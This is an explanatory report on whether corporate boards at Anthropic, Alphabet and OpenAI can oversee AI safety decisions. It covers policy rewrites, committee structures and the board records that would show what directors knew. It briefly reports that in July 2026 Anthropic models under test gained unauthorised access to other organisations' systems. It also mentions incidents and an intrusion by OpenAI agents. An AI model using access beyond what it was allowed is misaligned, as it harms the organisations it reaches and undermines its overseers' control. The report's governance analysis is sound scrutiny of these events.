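Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards that its models need as they become more capable. The original version committed Anthropic to pausing if its safeguards fell behind. A rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026 weakened this commitment, so Anthropic might not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The previous version of Anthropic's central safety policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Anthropic followed that rule, the directors voted on the rewrite and the trustees gave their views. Chris Liddell joined the board that month, so he had at most about three weeks as a director to study the rewrite. The other directors may have had much longer.

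Giving directors more time probably wouldn't have changed the outcome. Anthropic dropped the commitment deliberately, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors continued. A director could study that argument for a month and still agree with it. Critics thought the decision reflected how far safety methods were falling behind. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told the magazine the change was more evidence that society wasn't prepared for catastrophic risks from AI.

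Directors who disagreed would also have had limited power. The Trust had elected at most three of the six directors in February, and Dario Amodei could reportedly break a tie. The best explanation for the rewrite is that the directors were willing to accept it, and their limited power would matter only if some of them objected. The minutes would record any votes against it, but directors who had doubts might have voted in favour anyway.

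The previous policy also gave directors a small part in individual releases. If a model needed stronger safeguards, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether those safeguards were good enough. They had to send the decision and supporting reports to the board and the Trust before going ahead. The release would continue even if a busy director didn't comment on the papers.

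#### The July test incidents

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations during tests. The models had accidentally been given internet access, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and did not break out of their test environments. Directors would normally learn about a mistake like this afterwards, so the important question is what they asked for next, such as an outside investigation or a rule that Anthropic must tell them about such mistakes within a day.

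Public information about the board and the Trust since July mostly covers who sits on them. The two newest trustees are an economist and a physicist, which doesn't look like a response to a security failure. By October the board had a safety and risk committee, but this was a response only if the board set it up, or gave it more work, after the incidents. Without the committee's starting date and first agendas, the July incidents don't favor any of the four explanations.

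### Alphabet's framework

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines levels of dangerous capability, such as a model's ability to help with cyberattacks, and the steps Google takes as a model approaches them. Under the February 2025 edition, the response plan goes to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", such as two councils at DeepMind and one at Google. Managers and staff sit on these councils. That edition doesn't send any decision to Alphabet's directors, though later editions may.

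The most likely obstacle for Alphabet's directors is therefore the process for bringing decisions to them. Their board could take over any decision, but someone would first have to raise it with them. If DeepMind's safety council approved a plan for a model close to a dangerous threshold, Alphabet's risk and compliance committee could learn about it months later, in a quarterly summary, or not at all. The committee's three members would receive the same summary even if they gave up their other posts.

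Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a first, short safety document for it about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a promise to be open about its safety tests. Google said it was meeting its commitments. Under the framework, the decision to release before publishing didn't have to go to the board, so the episode is almost no evidence of how busy the directors were.

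Alphabet could change this by adding one sentence to the framework to require DeepMind to notify the risk committee whenever a model reaches a threshold. The directors would then have more to read, and how much time they have would start to matter.

### Records that would decide between the explanations

The companies hold most of the evidence that could distinguish lack of time from the other explanations. The table lists the most useful records and what each would add.

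| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Board papers, with the dates they were sent | Whether a warning reached the directors, and how long they had to read it |
| Access logs from the software that delivers board papers | Whether a director opened the document before the meeting |
| Minutes and agendas | Whether the directors discussed the risk, for how long, and who was absent |
| Directors' emails to staff | Whether they asked follow-up questions, and what answer they got |
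| The contract that gives the SSC its approval right | Which decisions OpenAI needed the committee's agreement for |
| Testimony from directors and the staff who briefed them | Whether anyone postponed a meeting, skipped a report or softened a warning |

Most of these records are inconclusive on their own. If the SSC's June papers mentioned the message board and the access logs showed that nobody opened the papers until 20 July, lack of time would be the natural explanation. If members opened the papers in June and asked nothing, they may not have understood the warning or may not have wanted to act on it. If the papers never mentioned the message board, the problem started with the staff or executives who prepared them. If the SSC asked OpenAI to stop the tests and executives refused, the committee lacked authority in practice.

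The Next Web (2026) reports that House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions about its incidents, and that OpenAI replied without providing the logs they had requested, which Representative Greg Casar called deeply concerning. If the logs record what the agents did, they would show what staff could have noticed and when, but not what anyone told the directors.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California are best placed to get the rest of the record. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the Foundation, which has no shareholders, so investors in OpenAI Group have no ordinary right to inspect the committee's minutes. The agreement with California lets the attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. OpenAI must also publish an annual report on its mission, the first of which was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain in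 the report how it kept the SSC informed before the intrusion and when the committee has delayed models.

Shareholders of Anthropic and Alphabet have a better chance of seeing board records, because Delaware law lets them inspect minutes and papers for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. The shareholder who sued Blue Bell's directors over the listeria outbreak used this right, and the minutes he obtained recorded no regular discussion of food safety. Minutes from an AI developer could show a similar gap, but they would be less useful for showing that a director was too busy. Minutes record who attended and what they decided, but seldom who had read the papers.
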